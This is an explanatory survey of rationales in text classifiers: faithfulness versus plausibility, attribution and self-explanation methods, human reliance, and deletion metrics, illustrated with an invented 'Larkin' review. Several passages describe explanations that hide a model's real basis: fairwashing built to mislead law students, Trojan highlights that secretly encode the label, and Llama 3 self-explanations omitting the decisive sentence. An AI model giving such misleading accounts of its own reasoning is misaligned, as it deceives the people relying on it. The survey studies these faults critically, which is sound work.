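# Faithful and plausible rationales in text models and their effect on human trust

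## What a rationale is and the two standards for judging it

In research on language technology, a rationale is a subset of the words in a text that a system displays as the basis for a model's decision about that text. It usually appears as coloured highlighting, so researchers also call it a highlight. Another name is extractive rationale, because every word in it comes from the input. Researchers judge rationales by two standards. A rationale is faithful if the model relied on the highlighted words to produce its output, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. A rationale can meet one standard without meeting the other, and a person who only looks at the highlighted words can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

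Most of this research concerns text classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier might label a film review positive or negative, or an online comment toxic or harmless. Developers train it on labeled texts. Given a new text, it computes a probability for each category and outputs the most probable one. This output doesn't include a reason, so a further step has to produce the rationale.

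Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) set out the usual procedure in *UNIREX*, a framework for producing rationales. An extraction method gives each word *t* in the text a score *s*(*t*) for how strongly it influenced the model towards the label it predicted. The procedure then highlights the words whose scores are in the top *k* per cent, setting *r*(*t*) = 1 for those words and 0 for the rest. With *k* at 20, a ten-word review gets two highlighted words. The designer chooses *k*, so the same scores can produce few or many highlighted words.

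Anyone who shows a highlight is making a causal claim about one model and one text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps over words as claims about which parts of the input mattered more to the decision. The word "rationale" also has an older and looser use. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), a rationale is a snippet, typically marked by a person, that supports a category, such as "great movie" in a positive review. A human-annotated rationale like this records why a person thinks the label fits, and no model is needed to produce it.

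### The Larkin review

Suppose a classifier is given an invented review, "Another Larkin film. The acting is superb," and labels it positive mainly because it names the director, Larkin. Larkin's films drew good reviews in the training data, so the classifier learned the name as a strong sign of a positive review. The word "superb" contributed only a little.

Highlighting "superb" is plausible because readers would accept the word as a reason to call the review positive, but it is unfaithful because another word had more influence on this classifier. That word was "Larkin". Highlighting it is faithful but implausible, since a director's name is not praise. The classifier's reliance on the name is easy to miss here because the label is correct whichever word is highlighted. But if Larkin makes a bad film and someone writes "Another Larkin film. I left after an hour", the same classifier may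 well call that review positive too.

Real classifiers have behaved like this. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word, trained on sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" received a strongly positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal received a more negative weight than the word "failure".

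The evidence from larger models is more mixed. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested two widely studied pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, by editing suspicious surface patterns out of texts and measuring whether the model's probability for the associated label fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, nine of ten candidate patterns influenced BERT and six influenced RoBERTa. No candidate pattern influenced either model when the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The search began from a sample of 5,000 training texts per task and could easily have missed one director's name, but the result is a reason to treat Larkin as a clean teaching case rather than a typical fault of modern sentiment models.

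### Where highlights come from

Four kinds of method produce most highlights, and they differ in how closely they are tied to the model's computation.

An attribution score is a number that an explanation method gives to each input word of a trained model to express the word's importance to the output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe three families of methods. Gradient methods calculate how steeply the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Propagation methods start from the output and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, until each input word has a share. Occlusion methods blank out a word, run the model again and use the fall in the output as that word's score. All three usually cover the whole path from input to output. A list of separate scores cannot show how words act in combination, as "not"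 and "bad" do.

Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because the network already produces them for every prediction. Attention is a mechanism inside many neural networks that sets how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the computation. There is one weight for each word, so the weights can be shown as a heat-map by colouring the words. However, the network applies them to internal representations that may already mix in information from other words, so a large weight on "superb" could reflect the influence of "Larkin". For this reason, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, consider such heat-maps misleading as explanations.

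Jain and colleagues' own remedy follows a line of work that began with *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). In a select-then-predict model, one part picks words and a second part classifies from those words alone. Jain and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, score the words with any method, keep the top-scoring words, and train a new classifier that receives only those words. No other word can affect the new classifier's output, however complicated that classifier is. This doesn't explain why the first stage kept those words, and if it kept both "Larkin" and "superb", it doesn't show which of them the new classifier relied on. Chan and colleagues note that select-then-predict models also usually lose some accuracy, because the second part never receives the full text.

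The newest way to get a rationale is to ask the model for one. A self-explanation is a rationale or written explanation that a language model gives for its own answer when asked. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) gives an example in which the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, the user asks for the most important word, and the model outputs "hate". The model generates that word the same way it generates any other text, without a separate record of how it reached the label.

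When Doi and colleagues blacked out the word that the model had named, the label changed in only 12 and 13 per cent of cases for two older models. But even blacking out the most influential word, which they found by trying each word in turn, changed the label in only 34 and 30 per cent. More recent evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four open language models to quote the relevant words, and found the quotations at least as faithful overall as the words that human annotators had marked. Attribution methods, by contrast, often gave their highest scores to formatting markers that no reader would recognise as evidence. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined a related form of self-explanation, in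 which the model edits the text to change its own answer. Each doubling of model size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points in faithfulness.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction is now standard, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) applies it almost unchanged to the written explanations of large language models. The terms are less settled, since Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity" among the near-synonyms for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" among those for plausibility.

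Both properties come in degrees. A highlight that covers "Larkin" and "superb" together is more faithful than "superb" alone and more plausible than "Larkin" alone. Plausibility also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Similarly, a film enthusiast who knows Larkin's record might find the name a good clue. Researchers measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by computing how much a rationale overlaps with human-annotated ones.

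Whether a rationale is faithful is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on what readers think of it. Nobody can establish faithfulness just by studying the highlighted review. They have to intervene, for example by deleting words from the review and running the model again.

A rationale can be faithful or plausible whether or not the label is correct. For example, a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of what produced it. A rationale can also be both faithful and plausible. Jain and colleagues wanted rationales that were faithful by construction, and they also ran a small user study on how readable people found them. The table shows the four combinations for the Larkin review. Its first row requires a different classifier, one that depends on "superb".

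| Combination | Highlight and classifier | What a user might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | "superb", from a classifier that depends on "superb" | The label must be right. (The same cue would mislead the classifier on "superb acting, wasted on a dreadful film".) |
| Faithful but implausible | "Larkin", from a classifier that depends on the name | The label is wrong, or the highlighting is broken. |
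| Unfaithful but plausible | "superb", from a classifier that depends on the name | The classifier responds to praise and will recognise a bad review of a Larkin film. |
| Unfaithful and implausible | "The", from a classifier that depends on the name | The classifier decides by meaningless words, so all its answers are worthless. |

A user who sees "superb" highlighted can't tell whether the highlight is faithful or misleading, because the review, the label and the highlight are identical in both cases and only the classifier differs. A highlight on "Larkin" looks wrong but is informative, because the user can correctly infer from it that this label happens to be right and that the classifier needs watching.

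### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Whether this matters in practice depends on how people use highlights, and "trust" covers several things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers on people who make decisions with AI advice, separates trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour. People report their trust in a questionnaire. They rely on the model when they accept its answer or change their own to match it.

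*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. The ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so a person could think little of a system and still follow it, perhaps because they have no alternative.

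Appropriate reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Counting agreement is not enough to measure reliance, because a person who would have called the Larkin review positive anyway has not relied on the classifier. Twenty of the 22 papers therefore used a two-step design in which people answered alone, then saw the model's advice and could revise their answer. The most informative cases are disagreements, where a mistaken person can switch to the model's correct answer or a correct person can reject the model's wrong one.

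Whether more trust helps people depends on how accurate the classifier is. Suppose that a classifier with two labels is right on 80 reviews in 100, and that adding highlights raises people's acceptance of its answers from 70 to 90 per cent, equally for right and wrong answers. Before the change, people accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, which makes 62 correct decisions. Afterwards they accept 72 and reject 2, which makes 74. If the classifier is right on only 40 reviews in 100, the same change in acceptance lowers the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42. In both cases, people defer to the classifier more but get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

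*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding written explanations to AI advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations which mark the important features of an input have rarely produced appropriate reliance.

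Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. Trust based on a polished interface fails the test, since the interface looks just as good with a worse model. Trust based on a plausible highlight with no connection to the model's computation fails for the same reason. A method that always highlights words of praise would still highlight "superb" however badly the classifier handled other Larkin films. Distrust can be warranted too, and a user who becomes more careful after seeing "Larkin" highlighted has benefited from the highlight.

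The definitions can't establish whether plausible but unfaithful highlights, like "superb", inflate people's trust. They also can't establish whether people doubt the label, doubt the explanation, or learn something true about the model when the highlighted words contradict their intuitions, as "Larkin" does.

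## Arguments for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart

When Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 for separating the two standards, most papers on explanation methods didn't state which one they were measuring, and some mixed them up. In Jacovi and Goldberg's main example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is mistaken about the basis for the prediction and, with nothing odd in the explanation to prompt a question, has no reason to look further. They think this may be the worst case, because the faithfulness of the explanation has legal consequences.

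An experiment came close to the situation of their imaginary judge. *Fairwashing* means explaining an unfair model in a way that hides its unfair features. Lakkaraju and Bastani used explanations of this kind to raise 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; "XAI" stands for explainable AI). Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, so the result shows that plausible explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary ones do.

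### Rules for measuring faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping people's opinions out of measurements of faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful is pointless, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out gold labels, the reference answers that people supply. An explanation method has to work when the model is wrong as well as when it is right, but gold labels show what the model should have done. In the Larkin review, an annotator would mark "superb", so a method that correctly reported that the model relied on "Larkin" would score zero, and one that wrongly reported "superb" would get full marks.

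Researchers who argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart don't object to measuring plausibility under its own name, and many researchers do. A review cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* covers 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of them.

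Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every method would fail. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a critic who searches long enough will find an input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

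*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this graded view and adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation. But researchers haven't agreed on the scale. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that evaluators have to justify those choices by the intended use. For a bank that must tell a rejected applicant its principal reasons, as US law requires, the relevant considerations include the form of the notice and the purpose of the disclosure.

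### Random words and random punctuation

Many studies test explanations by measuring how well users do a task when shown them. Jacovi and Goldberg devised a thought experiment to show that such a study can't establish faithfulness. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. None of the highlights reflects the model's computation, but users would still make better decisions, because they would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the ones with highlighted punctuation.

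Suppose that a two-label classifier is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and that a user working alone is right on 75 per cent of reviews, whether or not the classifier gets them right. The user accepts the label when content words are highlighted and otherwise decides alone. If content words are highlighted with every correct label and no wrong one, the user makes 95 correct decisions: the classifier's 80 plus 15 of the remaining 20. Even if content words are highlighted with only 90 per cent of the correct labels and with 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the user makes 84 correct decisions, which is still more than either the classifier or the user would make alone.

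*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves two theorems, the first for the case where plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *h* the user's. If the user accepts each answer with the same probability *p* and otherwise decides alone, their joint accuracy is *pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*. This is a weighted average of *m* and *h*, so it can't exceed the larger one.

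The second theorem gives conditions for doing better than both, and they require people to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Let *a* be the probability of accepting a correct answer and *b* the probability of accepting a wrong one. If the user is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the pair beats the model alone when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)*h* > *m*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

The inequality contains no term for faithfulness. Its left side is the share of cases in which the user rejects a wrong answer and gets the right one, and its right side is the share in which the user rejects a correct answer and ends up with a wrong one. In the weaker pattern above, these shares are 6 and 2 per cent.

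When a study finds that users make better decisions with highlights, it shows that plausible highlights tended to accompany correct outputs, but it doesn't show whether the highlights were faithful. Worse decisions don't show that highlights are unfaithful either, because a faithful but implausible highlight, such as one on "Larkin", could lead users to reject a correct label.

The punctuation system would also pass a forward prediction test, in which people see an input and an explanation and guess what the model will output. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, consider this test a very direct measure of faithfulness because they think people can succeed only if the explanation is faithful. But a user who has noticed the pattern can read the review, decide on a label, and predict that the classifier will output the same label if content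 words are highlighted and the opposite label if commas are. Someone who read every review correctly would go from predicting 80 outputs in 100 to predicting all of them, using highlights that have nothing to do with the classifier's reasons.

The highlights are not useless, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe the imaginary system as "concretely useful". It would even pass the test for warranted trust that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed, since a worse model would produce more highlighted commas and users would trust it less. But the highlights only warn the user of errors, which a plain warning light could do without misrepresenting which words affected the decision. A developer who wanted to fix the classifier's errors would learn nothing from the commas, and a person contesting a decision would be arguing about words that had no effect on it. The perfect version would also probably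 need a component that detects the classifier's errors, and with only two labels, that component could correct them too.

### Faithful highlights that still mislead

One response is to use select-then-predict models, in which one part highlights words in the input and a second part is guaranteed to predict from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that even with this guarantee, the highlights can mislead.

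One kind of failure is called a Trojan explanation. The first part of the model computes a label from the full text and encodes it in which words it highlights, for example the beginning of a review for "positive" and the end for "negative". The second part recovers the label from the position of the highlighted words and ignores their meaning. The model could also highlight commas for one label and full stops for the other, or encode the label in the number of highlighted capital letters. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards correct labels, and a code can produce them as well as a meaningful choice of words can.

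To test whether real highlights carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the mask alone, a string of ones and zeros marking which positions are highlighted. For a model of the type that Lei and colleagues introduced, this classifier recovered the model's decisions on IMDB film reviews 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For the method of Jain and colleagues, the figure was 54 per cent. On news articles with four topics, the figures were 41 and 35 per cent, against 25 per cent by chance. On a dataset with three labels, however, the masks from the Lei model contained almost no information about its decisions.

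Jacovi and Goldberg say the experiment doesn't prove that the second part uses the pattern. A mask can reveal the label without being a code. For example, if happy reviewers tend to open with their verdict and unhappy ones save it for the end, a model that highlights the verdict will produce different masks for the two labels. But the experiment does show that the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't rule out a code.

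The other failure they describe is the dominant selector, in which the second part does respond to the meaning of the highlighted word, but the first part has already determined the label on other grounds. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the label. The first part still highlights "disappointed", because it was trained to imitate human-annotated rationales and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason.

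"Disappointed" alone is a weaker clue, because reviewers also write "not disappointed". But the first part passes the word on only when it has already computed a negative label. In the second part's input, the word therefore reliably goes with negative reviews, and the second part outputs "negative" every time.

The Larkin classifier could work in the same way. Its first part would highlight "superb" in response to the director's name, and its second part would label the review positive from "superb" alone. The highlight would be plausible and provably the second part's only input, yet the name would have determined the label. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues more generally that a powerful enough selector can make the prediction itself and pass it on through the rationale, so the rationale is no easier to interpret than the process that selected it.

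Jacovi and Goldberg couldn't name a formal property that makes Trojan explanations undesirable. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer one. Let *y* be the label, let *x*ᵥ = *a* mean that the words at positions *v* are *a*, and let *E*ᵥ = 1 mean that the method highlighted exactly those positions. An explanation is encoding if, for some highlights that actually occur,

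P(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*, *E*ᵥ = 1) ≠ P(*y* | *x*ᵥ = *a*).

A method's choice of words can carry information about the label beyond what the words themselves carry. Puli and colleagues give the example of a method that highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither is a symptom, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which one is highlighted.

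They found encoding in self-explanations too. They gave Llama 3, a language model, reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt asked for the sentiment and all the words the answer was based on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. A reader who saw only "resplendent" highlighted could not tell that the last sentence had swapped the adjectives. The reviews are contrived and Llama 3 is now an old model, but the dominant selector produces the same omission.

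### Social attribution and the ethics of plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between what a model does and what people assume it is doing. They draw on a 1944 social psychology study by Heider and Simmel, in which people who watched animated shapes described them as having emotions and intentions. People treat models similarly. Someone who notices that a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution and distinguish it from causal attribution, an accurate account of the steps that led to the output. Faithfulness covers only causal attribution. People will understand an explanation correctly only if the model's behaviour also matches the purpose they read into it.

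People could reasonably take a highlight for a summary, meaning the model picked out the important words first and then decided from them, or for evidence, meaning the model decided first and then found words that support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Its first part may have fixed the label before choosing any words, in which case the highlight isn't a summary, and nothing ensures that the chosen words support a decision made on the full text.

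Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to have the model label the full text first. A selector then looks for words that are enough on their own for the same model to give the same label, and the system checks that they are. This rules out hidden codes, because the highlight can no longer influence the decision. But it doesn't solve the Larkin problem. If "superb" alone is enough for a positive label, it passes the check even though "Larkin" had more influence on the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlight needn't contain everything the model used. A reader can therefore treat it as supporting evidence, but in this case would be wrong to treat it as the main reason. In the later *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) make the success of an explanation depend partly on what the person understands from it.

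Jacovi and Goldberg reject, on ethical grounds, training for plausibility as a way to fix Trojan highlights, which usually look strange. People sometimes give explanations to persuade, but the user of a model wants to understand its decision, including when the decision is wrong. Training for plausibility gives the system a goal that its user doesn't share. If the model is wrong, a persuasive highlight makes the error harder to notice, and Jacovi and Goldberg liken an error presented this way to a deliberate lie rather than an innocent mistake.

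The comparison is loose because a classifier doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Its developers do have intentions when they choose what to train for, so the argument works better as a claim about their responsibility. It is strongest in cases like the Iran review, where training hides a cue that people would find objectionable. It is weak against a highlight that is plausible because the model actually depends on the words a person would choose.

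### Generating reasons and explaining decisions

The same problem arises in research on human decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses studies in which a language model predicts what a person will choose and writes out why. The model deserves credit for correct predictions and for plausible reasons that somebody might have had, but researchers need evidence that its account tracks what actually produced the choice before they claim that it has explained the decision.

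A model might predict that someone will turn down a gamble and attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A program that knew only the person's choice could write an equally convincing explanation, so the quality of the explanation isn't evidence about the cause. To get such evidence, Wang suggests offering gambles for which loss aversion and a general dislike of risk predict different choices, or describing the same outcomes as gains instead of losses, and checking whether the model's account still holds.

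People's reports about themselves are unreliable in a similar way. Wang cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work on how little access people may have to the processes behind their own judgments. Johansson and colleagues (2005) secretly manipulated the outcomes of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for them. Wang argues that checking models' explanations doesn't hold models to a higher standard than people, because psychologists also treat people's self-reports as data that need checking.

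Wang's paper concerns accounts of human decisions, so it applies to highlights only by analogy. Highlights are much easier to check, though, because a researcher can remove one word and rerun the classifier, while a psychologist can't rerun a person's decision that way.

### Explanations that nobody can use

A critic could accept all of these arguments and still think they put too much weight on faithfulness. People ask for explanations because they want to understand something or act on it, and an accurate account that nobody can follow doesn't help them. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or a decision understandable to the people with a stake in it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and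 suggests that they may benefit more from explanations that fit their context than from exhaustive algorithmic detail.

Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be at least minimally faithful and intelligible. They add that it must be plausible to be intelligible, because people struggle to make sense of something that contradicts their intuitions. They give the example of a model that classes a student as disengaged for doing well on a problem, which a teacher would find nonsensical.

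That last step is doubtful, because people can understand an explanation and still think it gives a bad reason. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of an image classifier that tells bees from flies by relying on the flowers in the picture. Flowers are a poor reason to call an insect a bee, but once a caption states that the classifier used them, anyone can follow how it reached its answer. "Larkin" could be explained in the same way, with a note that his films got good reviews in the training data. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, and people could only draw that conclusion from an explanation they understood.

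The philosophy of science offers a better defence of imperfect explanations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that scientists have never insisted on strict fidelity to the truth and routinely use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model. Sullivan aims to distinguish these from deceptive explanations, which fits with treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that highlights "Larkin" and omits the small contribution of "superb" still helps a user anticipate the classifier's next mistake, while an equally simple one that highlights "superb" and omits "Larkin" hides the source of that mistake.

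Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that a faithful explanation can be too technical to use, but maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The punctuation system is a narrow exception, because its users can safely act on the warning that a label is probably wrong, as long as they don't believe what the highlights imply about why.

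## Testing whether a rationale reflects the model's computation

Researchers usually test a rationale by deleting words from the text and running the model again. If the highlighted words drove the prediction, the model's confidence should fall when they are removed and stay mostly intact when the model is given only those words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these two expectations into scores that became standard. ERASER contains seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each label, but computing the two scores requires only a model, a text and a highlight.

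### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *x* be the full text and *r* the rationale. Let *m* be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the rationale is removed, and a large fall counts as faithful. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the model receives only the rationale, and a small fall counts as faithful. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a rationale that is sufficient in the ordinary sense gets a low score. Some later papers reverse the direction. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), for example, high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better.

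Suppose the classifier gives the review "Another Larkin film. The acting is superb" a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Without "Larkin" the probability is 0.30, and for "Larkin" alone it is 0.86. Without "superb" it is 0.84, and for "superb" alone it is 0.55. (All five numbers are invented.)

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| "Larkin" | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 |
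| "superb" | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

"Larkin" does well on both scores. Without the name, the classifier labels the review negative even with "superb" still there, and the name alone nearly restores the original confidence. "Superb" does badly on both, since deleting it changes little and keeping only that word gives the classifier little confidence in either label. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means the model became more confident without the highlighted words.

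Neither score has a natural pass mark. A sufficiency of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing what the classifier would output for an empty review. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) builds that comparison into its measure by subtracting the empty-text probability first. If that probability is 0.50 here, "Larkin" alone keeps (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 90 per cent, of what the full text added, while "superb" alone keeps about 12 per cent.

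An attribution method scores every word, so researchers must choose how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the results. They also report scores for words in random order, which provide a baseline needed to interpret a method's scores. On film reviews, random orderings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, compared with 0.187 and 0.093 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

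### Shortened texts that look nothing like the training data

A model can lose confidence because removing words has made its input strange, whether or not those words mattered to the original prediction. "Another film. The acting is superb" still reads like a review, but the single word "superb" doesn't, and neither does a long review with half its words missing. Strange input could explain some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.55 in the Larkin example.

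Basu and Chakraborty measured how badly this can inflate comprehensiveness, using steps in the written reasoning of ten large language models. They compared the raw score with a stricter test, which measures how often the chosen steps beat a random selection of the same size. The two tests disagreed in 53 of 120 combinations of model, task and measure, and in 49 of those 53 only the raw score was favourable. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film-review sentences, yet the chosen steps beat random ones only 20 per cent of the time, because removing almost anything would have damaged its output.

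One remedy is to retrain the model on the shortened texts. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this idea to a method called ROAR. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar to the model, but it also changes the model under test. A classifier retrained on reviews without directors' names would learn to use words like "superb" instead, so its confidence might hardly fall even though the original classifier relied on the name "Larkin".

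Another remedy is to replace the unhighlighted words with words from other texts. Basu and Chakraborty compared this with plain deletion in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. Each time, they kept the 20 per cent of words with the highest attribution scores and counted how often these beat 50 random selections. The choice of method could reverse the result. When a Llama 3.2 model judged whether one sentence follows from another, highlights based on attention beat the random selections 86 per cent of the time under deletion but 43 per cent under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's highlights did better under replacement, at 92 per cent compared with 71 per cent under deletion. Most differences between the methods were far smaller, and on short texts the median was under two percentage points. Still, switching methods moved 5 of 28 attention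 results across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence of faithfulness.

They also report that highlights did worse than random words in 18 of 56 settings under deletion. In 16 of those 18, however, the highlights beat random words between 40 and 50 per cent of the time, so "no better than random" describes most of them more fairly.

A softer form of deletion blanks out words at random. In the sufficiency test, a word's score is its chance of being kept, so a word with a score of 0.9 survives nine times in ten. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this can favor methods that give higher scores overall. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps six words in ten, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps only three, so the first can look better just because more of the text survives.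 Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. After this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models they tested.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a given kind of alteration and the model's training included texts altered in that way. By this standard, deletion tests are invalid for a classifier trained only on complete reviews. Chan and colleagues' UNIREX comes closer to meeting the standard because it trains the classifier and the highlighter together, with the two deletion scores among the training goals, so the classifier is trained on shortened texts too. But a good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the system was trained to achieve it.

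### Words that matter in combination

Deletion scores can also mislead when words depend on each other. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.85 probability of being positive, "bad" 0.10 and "not" 0.40. Highlighting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75, which is excellent, and a sufficiency of 0.45, which is poor. The scores differ because the prediction depends on "not" but also requires "bad".

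Redundancy has the opposite effect. If a review calls the acting superb and the script brilliant, either word may be enough for a confident positive label. Deleting only one then changes almost nothing, so each word has a comprehensiveness near zero. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that neither word mattered, even though the prediction depends on having at least one of them.

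*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* extends both scores to explanations made of interacting words or phrases. It counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the fall in probability, and it deletes the same number of distinct words for each type of explanation. Otherwise, deleting phrases would remove more text than deleting single words, and phrase explanations would look more comprehensive for that reason alone.

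Because the scores measure different things, they can rank methods differently. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention did better than random ordering on comprehensiveness (0.105 to 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 to 0.487), where lower is better. Another measure is the fraction of the top-ranked words that a researcher must remove before the label changes. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that do best on this measure may have the worst sufficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check of whether the word scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline input. Some attribution methods guarantee this sum by design, so passing the check is not evidence that they rank the words correctly.

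A single favourable score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Agreement between several measures, each compared with a random baseline, is better evidence. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Deletion tests on large language models

Researchers still apply both scores to large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for instance, uses them to study how removing attention layers from a model affects its explanations. But these models are harder to test than most small classifiers because they can draw on extensive knowledge from training as well as the input. A model that recognises a famous film from its plot summary may label the summary using what it learned about the film in training, whichever sentences one deletes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*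 encountered this problem with generated biographies, where models could produce plausible text even without the relevant source sentences.

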